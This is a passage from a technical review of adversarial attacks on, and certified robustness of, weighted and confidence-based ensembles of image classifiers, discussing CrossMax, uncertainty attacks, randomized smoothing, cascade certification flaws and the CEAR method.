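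They also compared rules on the same members, ten separately trained networks. At a limit of 6 steps, CrossMax was 17 times as accurate as a standard ensemble on CIFAR-10. This is the right kind of comparison, but it used standard gradient attacks, which CrossMax can obstruct. For each class, the median depends on the score of only one member (or two, with an even number), so an attacker can use the gradient to change only that member's score. Once that score changes, a different member's score may become the median. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this effect as an advantage, but it can prevent an attack from finding adversarial inputs that exist.

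In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported an adaptive attack that reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that their code allowed larger changes to the image than the test permitted. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit of 8 steps to the previous round's image instead of the original. The total change reached about 30 steps after four rounds and could in principle reach 160.

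The four researchers acknowledged the mistake and joined three others who had been testing the same defence. Their corrected results appear in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). The seven trained the defence with its designers' public code and attacked 100 test images from each collection, repeating each measurement ten times because the defence is randomised. Each of the last three attacks in the table below extends the one in the row above it.

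| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made against a plain mean, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over repeated runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more runs and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Taking the better of this attack and a second one for each image left 10.9% and 13.6%. The most important result for weighting rules, in the fourth row, is that adversarial images made with a plain mean in place of CrossMax worked much better against the full defence than images made by attacking it directly. If CrossMax had been protecting the system without hiding its gradients, this substitution should have made the attack weaker.

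The original evaluation also failed a check with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version within the limit. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, using attacks that respected the limit. This is less than half the accuracy originally claimed, and it is compatible with the corrected results because the model was different. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong class as the model. Such images would not be adversarial in the usual sense, because their true class has arguably changed. But two images and an informal audience are too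 little evidence to establish how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes looked like the new class.

Standard attacks are more dependable on other kinds of defence. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) found that using 17 attacks instead of one changed the measured robustness of top-ranked CIFAR-10 models by less than one percentage point. The multi-scale ensemble's measured robustness on CIFAR-10 differed by about 51 points between AutoAttack and the adaptive attack.

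### Changing the uncertainty but not the label

An attacker can also target the reliability signal alone. In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2025) credit Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) with the first attack of this kind. The attack makes a classifier less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong, without changing any predicted label. It targeted a system that rejects uncertain predictions.

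The same approach could defeat an ensemble. Suppose that two members are right with 75% confidence, and a third has made an ordinary mistake with 60% confidence. The plain average gives the wrong class 37%. If an attack lowers the two correct members to 55% and raises the third to 95%, the average gives the wrong class 62%, and CBW-D with r = 1 gives it 86%. No member has changed its answer, so a majority vote would still be right and each member's measured accuracy would not change. However, the attacker needs one alteration that shifts all three members in these directions, which may be hard to find.

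Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker can move the uncertainty of 23 adversarially trained models, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. They attacked 8,000 images from each dataset, once to maximize the model's uncertainty and once to minimize it. They measured uncertainty as entropy, and the uncertainty span is the average gap between the two results.

The spans on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 (15% to 40% of the maximum possible entropy), excluding one model with unreliable results. On ImageNet they ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 (20% to 33% of the maximum). Ledda and colleagues also tested two models that label every pixel of an image. The one without adversarial training had a span of 2.64 out of a possible 3.04, so an attacker could set its uncertainty to almost any value. The adversarially trained one had a span of 0.25.

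Part of the explanation is that adversarial training makes models less confident to begin with. Consider an input that belongs to class A with probability z, where z is above ½, and an attacker who can lower the model's probability for the true class by β. If the model gives class A a probability of α, its average loss under attack is

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

The loss is lowest when α = z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the best α is 0.82, so training favours a probability below the true one. An attacker who wants high confidence then has to raise the probability further. This only shows that the attacker starts from a less favourable point, so the evidence that the attack itself is weaker has to come from the measurements.

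Under attacks designed to raise confidence, most of the CIFAR-10 models stayed underconfident, but half of the ImageNet models became overconfident. One ImageNet model went from almost perfect calibration to an average overconfidence of 28 percentage points.

Robust labels also don't guarantee robust uncertainty. One CIFAR-10 model kept the right label under attack 64% of the time but had the widest span, 0.92, while another kept it only 52% of the time and had a span of 0.34. The first model was also the worst at recognising unfamiliar images under attack. On photographs from classes outside its training data, the AUROC of its uncertainty fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so it was usually more certain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. For five other models, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. An engineer who chooses ensemble members by accuracy under attack could therefore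 pick one with very unstable weights.

The excluded model had the smallest span, 0.15. Ledda and colleagues consider this figure unreliable because the model's design is known to hide gradients. Gradient masking can therefore make an uncertainty estimate look robust, just as it can with predictions. Their study covers only single models and uncertainty computed from one set of output probabilities. It doesn't test estimates based on the variance between repeated predictions, which the weighting network for web requests uses.

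### What a convincing test would include

A test of a learned weighting rule should attack the complete system, using gradients that pass through the weights as well as the members. If the rule selects a member or sorts scores, the attack needs a smooth substitute for that step. The attack should also maximise a loss that is high only when the final decision is wrong. Cui and colleagues ran part of such a test when they also attacked the output that selects a member, but Qin and colleagues did not attack their selection rule directly.

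An attack on a random system needs to sample the system repeatedly at every step. Zhang and colleagues found that taking more samples helped a great deal up to about 100 but brought no consistent improvement after that. They also attacked images the system had already misclassified, because a random system may classify them correctly on another run. The final accuracy should be an average over several runs.

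Transfer attacks can find weaknesses that direct attacks miss. The tester can make adversarial inputs against each member, the same ensemble with equal weights, and ensembles of similar design, then test them all on the full system. If inputs made for the equal-weight version work better than those made for the full system, the direct attack is too weak and its result shouldn't count as evidence of robustness.

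Another useful test is to attack the weights while holding every member's label fixed, and to report how far the weights move. A rule may give sensible weights on ordinary and transferred inputs but still let an attacker shift most of the weight to any member they choose. The measurement could follow the example of the uncertainty span.

If the attack is working properly, accuracy shouldn't rise as the perturbation limit increases, and it should fall to the level of guessing when the limit is large enough to erase the image. After their own mistake, Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the adversarial inputs and using a separate program to check them against the original images and the original defence.

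A comparison of learned and equal weights has to use the same ensemble members and test each version against the strongest attack on it. Suppose an attack designed for equal weights leaves the equal-weight ensemble with 30% accuracy and the learned-weight ensemble with 50%, so the learned weights seem to add 20 points. If an attack designed for the learned weights then reduces that ensemble to 28%, and no attack reduces the equal-weight ensemble below 30%, the learned weights have made the system slightly less robust against an attacker who knows about them.

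## Guarantees proved for weighted ensembles

Certified robustness is a proof that no change to the input within a stated size can alter the prediction. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because a better attack might still succeed. In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) measure the size of a change as the Euclidean distance between the original and changed pixel values. They call a classifier r-robust at an input if every change smaller than r leaves its prediction the same.

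A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same when the input changes by less than a stated radius, so a wrong prediction can have one too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate for that radius. A proof about small changes to pixel values doesn't cover a cropped image or a reworded post.

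### Certificates from random noise

The usual way to certify a large network is randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and outputs the most common class. If that class would win a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change smaller than

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has a share p below it. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16. The proof works because a small change to the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the winning class can lose only a limited share. Yang and colleagues estimate p from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use a lower bound that holds with 99.9%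 confidence.

This proof makes no assumptions about how the classifier works, so it can cover an ensemble with any weighting rule, including one that computes new weights for every input. The whole ensemble must run on each noisy copy, and the certificate applies only to the smoothed system, not to the original ensemble.

Under randomized smoothing, the weighting rule only needs to choose the right class on most of the noisy copies to get a large certified radius. The noise is random, so unlike an attack, it isn't chosen to make one member confidently wrong.

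### What fixed weights can guarantee

Yang and colleagues also prove conditions that apply without smoothing. A weighted average with fixed weights is r-robust if, for every wrong class,

G ≤ M/r − βr

where M is the weighted average of the members' margins for the true class over that wrong class, and G is the rate at which M falls when the input moves in the worst direction. β limits how fast the members' gradients can change nearby. In other words, the margin has to survive a fall at rate G over a distance r, with an allowance for the slope getting steeper on the way. If G is greater than M/r + βr for any wrong class, the ensemble can't be r-robust. With M = 0.6, r = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the ensemble is robust if G is at most 1.0 and not robust if G is above 1.4. The theorem doesn't settle the cases in between.

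Large margins for the true class therefore help, and so do members with different gradients. If two members' margins each fall at a rate of 1 in their own worst direction, their unweighted average falls at a rate of 1 when the two directions are the same, 0.71 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they are opposite.

This theorem uses constant weights, so its condition doesn't cover attacks on weights that depend on the input, as in CBW-D or a learned rule.

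Yang and colleagues then derive the best fixed weights for two members, assuming that both are correct and robust to the same radius. With two classes, each member's weight should be inversely proportional to its margin, which is the opposite of confidence weighting. For example, if the margins are 0.8 and 0.4, the gradients are at right angles, and the members are almost linear, the formula guarantees the ensemble a radius 41% larger than the members' own with inverse weights, 34% larger with equal weights, and 21% larger with weights proportional to the margins. Inverse weights do better because a member with a larger margin can have a steeper gradient and still be robust to the same radius, and a lower weight stops that gradient from dominating. The result concerns the guaranteed radius, and the real one may be larger.

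### Following the member with the largest margin

The max-margin ensemble selects by confidence alone, outputting the prediction of whichever member has the largest margin between its first and second choices. Yang and colleagues prove when it is robust, assuming that the true class is always among each member's top two. At every input within the perturbation radius, the largest margin among the correct members must be at least as large as the largest margin among the incorrect ones.

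For two members, this leads to a direct comparison with the plain average. If there are only two classes, the rules always agree, because the member with the larger margin also decides the average. With more classes and the same assumption about the top two, the plain average is right whenever the max-margin ensemble is right, and sometimes when it is wrong:

| | True class | Class A | Class B | Margin |
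|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled member | 30% | 60% | 10% | 30 points |
| Correct member | 55% | 10% | 35% | 20 points |
| Plain average | 42.5% | 35% | 22.5% | |

The max-margin ensemble adopts the fooled member's prediction, class A, while the average predicts the true class. Averaging helps here because the members give different wrong classes the highest probability.

Yang and colleagues compare lower bounds on how often the max-margin ensemble and the weighted average are right under noise. They conclude that the max-margin ensemble is more robust when attacks transfer well between members, and the weighted average when they don't, and they report that numerical experiments support this. But the rule with the higher bound isn't necessarily the better one. For example, with two members and two classes the rules make identical decisions, yet if the members' probabilities for the true class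 are uniformly distributed, the bound for the max-margin ensemble allows a third more errors than the bound for the average. The proof also assumes that these probabilities are independent across members, which is hard to reconcile with attacks that transfer well.

The measured certified accuracies were almost the same. The table gives results from 2022 for smoothed ensembles of three adversarially trained ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10. "Diversity training", a method by Yang and colleagues, rewards ensemble members for large margins and different gradients.

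| System | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Plain average | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Max-margin | 57.6% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| Plain average, diversity training | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |
| Max-margin, diversity training | 60.2% | 39.4% | 30.4% | 20.1% |

Across all the radii and training methods tested on CIFAR-10, the two combination rules never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. The members' training affected the results much more than the choice of rule. Optimising the weights didn't help much either. SWEEN, an earlier method that does this, reached 22.4% at a radius of 1.5, compared with 24.2% for equal weights. On ImageNet, diversity training raised the plain average's certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 28.2% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered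 photographs from 55.2% to 49.8%.

### A theorem that assumes wrong members are less confident

In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) prove that an ensemble of two members makes fewer errors on average than a single classifier on a set of difficult inputs. Their theorem covers the plain average and the max combiner, which gives each class the highest probability that any member assigns to it and so always chooses the same class as the most confident member. Because the theorem concerns average error, it does not certify a prediction against every possible change to an input.

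These inputs come in pairs that are very similar but belong to different classes. Adversarial training makes a classifier's output change slowly as the input changes, so a member that is right about one input in a pair will give the other the same label and be wrong about it. Suppose that each member has a probability a of being right about any given input. A single member's error rate is then 1 − a. For two independent members, there are three possibilities:

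- Both are right about the same input, with probability 2a². The ensemble gets one of the two inputs wrong.
- Each is right about a different input, also with probability 2a². The ensemble gets both inputs right if the correct member prevails each time.
- At least one member is wrong about both inputs. The proof allows for the ensemble getting everything wrong.

The ensemble's error rate is therefore at most 1 − 3a², which is lower than 1 − a if a is above one third. (Deng and Mu give the threshold as 42.5%. Their formula treats a member's results on the two inputs as independent, although it can't be right about both. Correcting for this turns their figure into about one third.)

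The second case depends on the assumption that a correct prediction has a probability of at least 0.5 + 1/J and a wrong one has at most 0.5 + 1/J, where J is a number above 2 that also determines how similar the paired inputs are. A correct member is therefore always at least as confident as a wrong one, which is what an attacker tries to prevent in a confidence-weighted ensemble. In Deng and Mu's illustration, a correct member gives the true class 90% and a wrong member gives the other class 63%, so both combiners are right. If an attacker raised the 63% to 95%, both would be wrong.

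Deng and Mu partly checked the assumption on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, with the plain average as the target. In the three ensembles whose distributions they report, 20%, 44% and 50% of the members' correct predictions had probabilities below 0.5, which is too low for any value of J. They don't report the confidence of wrong predictions separately, so the upper limit remains untested. Their members were trained for adversarial robustness, and results from Grabinski and colleagues suggest that members with only ordinary training would do worse.

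The theorem gives the two combiners the same guarantee, but they performed very differently under attack. Deng and Mu applied both to ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks. Each row of the table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one method of training the members. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

| Training method | No attack, average | No attack, max | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, max |
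|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 80.9% | 80.7% | 36.8% | 9.3% |
| CLDL | 84.2% | 83.7% | 37.0% | 15.3% |
| Synergy-of-Experts | 82.2% | 82.4% | 32.7% | 18.4% |
| ADP | 82.1% | 80.1% | 35.5% | 27.7% |
| DVERGE | 85.1% | 84.9% | 39.2% | 35.2% |

Letting the most confident member decide, instead of averaging, made little difference on unaltered images but lowered accuracy by 4 to 27 percentage points under attack. Averaging also did better under AutoAttack with a sixth training method, and with all six on CIFAR-100. These results date from 2023 and used small networks, but the comparison is one of the most direct tests of confidence selection. It also helps explain why Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between their two rules, since they tested under random noise, which isn't designed to make any member confidently wrong.

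### Following a member that has a certificate

A certificate is a proof about one member's prediction on a given input. It doesn't automatically extend to an ensemble that chooses between members, even though it looks like an ideal basis for reliability weighting because it is more than a stated probability.

Yang and colleagues analyse an ensemble that smooths each member separately and uses the prediction of the one with the largest certified radius. They prove that the ensemble's certified radius is halfway between the largest and smallest radii of its members, counting a wrong member's radius as negative. If two correct members have radii of 1.0 and 0.2, the ensemble's radius is 0.6, which is worse than using the first member alone. A perturbation of size 0.7 could take the input 0.5 past the second member's boundary, giving that member a radius of 0.5 for a wrong class. The first member's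 radius might fall to 0.3, so the ensemble would switch to the wrong class.

A cascade runs its members in a fixed order and returns the first prediction that has a certificate for the required radius, or the last member's prediction if none has one. Earlier researchers treated that member's certificate as a certificate for the whole cascade. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is unsound, even if every member's certificate is correct.

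For example, suppose the input is a single number that the attacker can change by up to 1. The first member classifies inputs below 5 as "cat" and inputs above 5 as "dog". The second does the same, but with its boundary at 8. Each member has a certificate when the input is more than 1 away from that member's boundary.

| Input | First member | Second member | Cascade's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Dog, no certificate | Cat, certificate | Cat, certificate |
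| 6.2 | Dog, certificate | Cat, no certificate needed | Dog, certificate |

At an input of 5.5, the cascade certifies that no change of up to 1 can alter its answer, but a change of 0.7, to 6.2, does. The second member's certificate is correct, since that member still predicts "cat" at 6.2. The cascade's answer changes because it switches to a different member's prediction. An attacker can therefore exploit the selection rule without changing either member's prediction.

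Mangal and colleagues turned this into an attack. It looks for members whose predictions differ from the cascade's, then uses PGD to search for a small change to the input that gives one of them a certificate and removes the certificates of all the members before it. If computing the certificates is too slow, the attack instead makes the differing member more confident by raising the raw score of its current prediction. The attack can also target the last member, which needs no certificate if all the earlier ones have lost theirs.

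The tested cascades had been trained by other researchers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In the worst cases, the attack succeeded on 88% of the inputs that a cascade classified correctly and marked as certified, and it reduced one cascade's accuracy to 11%, compared with a reported certified accuracy of 97%. Under attack, a cascade's accuracy was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best single member.

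### Votes that can't move

Mangal and colleagues show that a weighted vote can have a sound certificate if the weights stay the same when the input changes. For example, if three of five equally weighted voters have certificates for "cat", "cat" wins after any allowed change to the input because the other two can't outvote them.

Even so, voting may not improve on the best member. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the members have to be both different enough and similar enough for it to help. For example, if three members with equal votes each correctly certify two of three inputs, and each misses a different one, every input has two certified votes. The ensemble's certified accuracy is then 100%, while each member's is 67%. If each member instead certifies only one input, and no two certify the same one, no input has a certified majority and the ensemble's certified accuracy is zero.

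Learning the weights can't remove this limitation. Suppose that the first member has correct certificates for 60% of the inputs, the second for 50% and the third for 40%, and that each set lies inside the one before it. An equal vote certifies 50%. Weighted voting can certify at most 60%, which requires giving the first member more than half of the total weight. That member then decides every vote, so the weights that maximise certified accuracy reduce the ensemble to a single model.

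### CEAR

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with weights based on certified accuracy. The method trains a teacher network, then uses its class probabilities as training labels for several student networks. Each student learns from images with a different level of noise, so that attacks on one are less likely to transfer to the others. The students form the ensemble, which can use either of two voting rules.

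One form of reliability weighting sets each student's weight in proportion to its certified accuracy on a validation set. Students that score 60%, 50% and 40% get weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The weights are the same for every input, so an attacker can't shift them, but they also don't adjust when an attack fools the student with the highest weight. If that student gives the wrong class a probability of 99% and the other two each give it 25%, the ensemble gives it 55% and misclassifies the input.

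The other rule uses the geometric median, which is the list of class probabilities with the smallest total distance to the students' lists. A few extreme predictions can't move it far. With two classes and an odd number of students, it is the middle value, so if three students give the wrong class probabilities of 25%, 25% and 99%, the ensemble gives it 25% and picks the right class. The rule therefore favours students that agree, and it fails if an attack fools most of the students.

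However, Sadig and colleagues describe this rule inconsistently. They define it as the true geometric median, but in analyzing its running time they describe averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. That average makes the same decisions as the log-odds rule, and with the same three students it gives the wrong class 69%. The two versions would behave in opposite ways in the situation the median is supposed to handle.

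Sadig and colleagues give a certification procedure for the weighted rule. It adds noise to copies of the input, runs the whole weighted ensemble on each copy, and takes the most common class. It then estimates that class's share from further noisy copies and issues a certificate only if a lower bound on the share is above one half. Otherwise it returns no answer. This avoids the cascade's mistake because the weights are fixed and noise is added before the ensemble votes. The certificate covers the combined answer over many noisy copies, not the answer from a single noisy run.

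Sadig and colleagues report higher certified accuracy on average than earlier methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, along with larger certified radii and less transfer of attacks between members. They recommend the geometric median for small changes, when the students are confident and consistent, and the weighted rule for larger ones. But the size of the attacker's change is unknown in deployment. Designers would have to fix one rule in advance or have the system choose between them from the students' outputs. If the system chooses, the certificate would have to cover that choice too.
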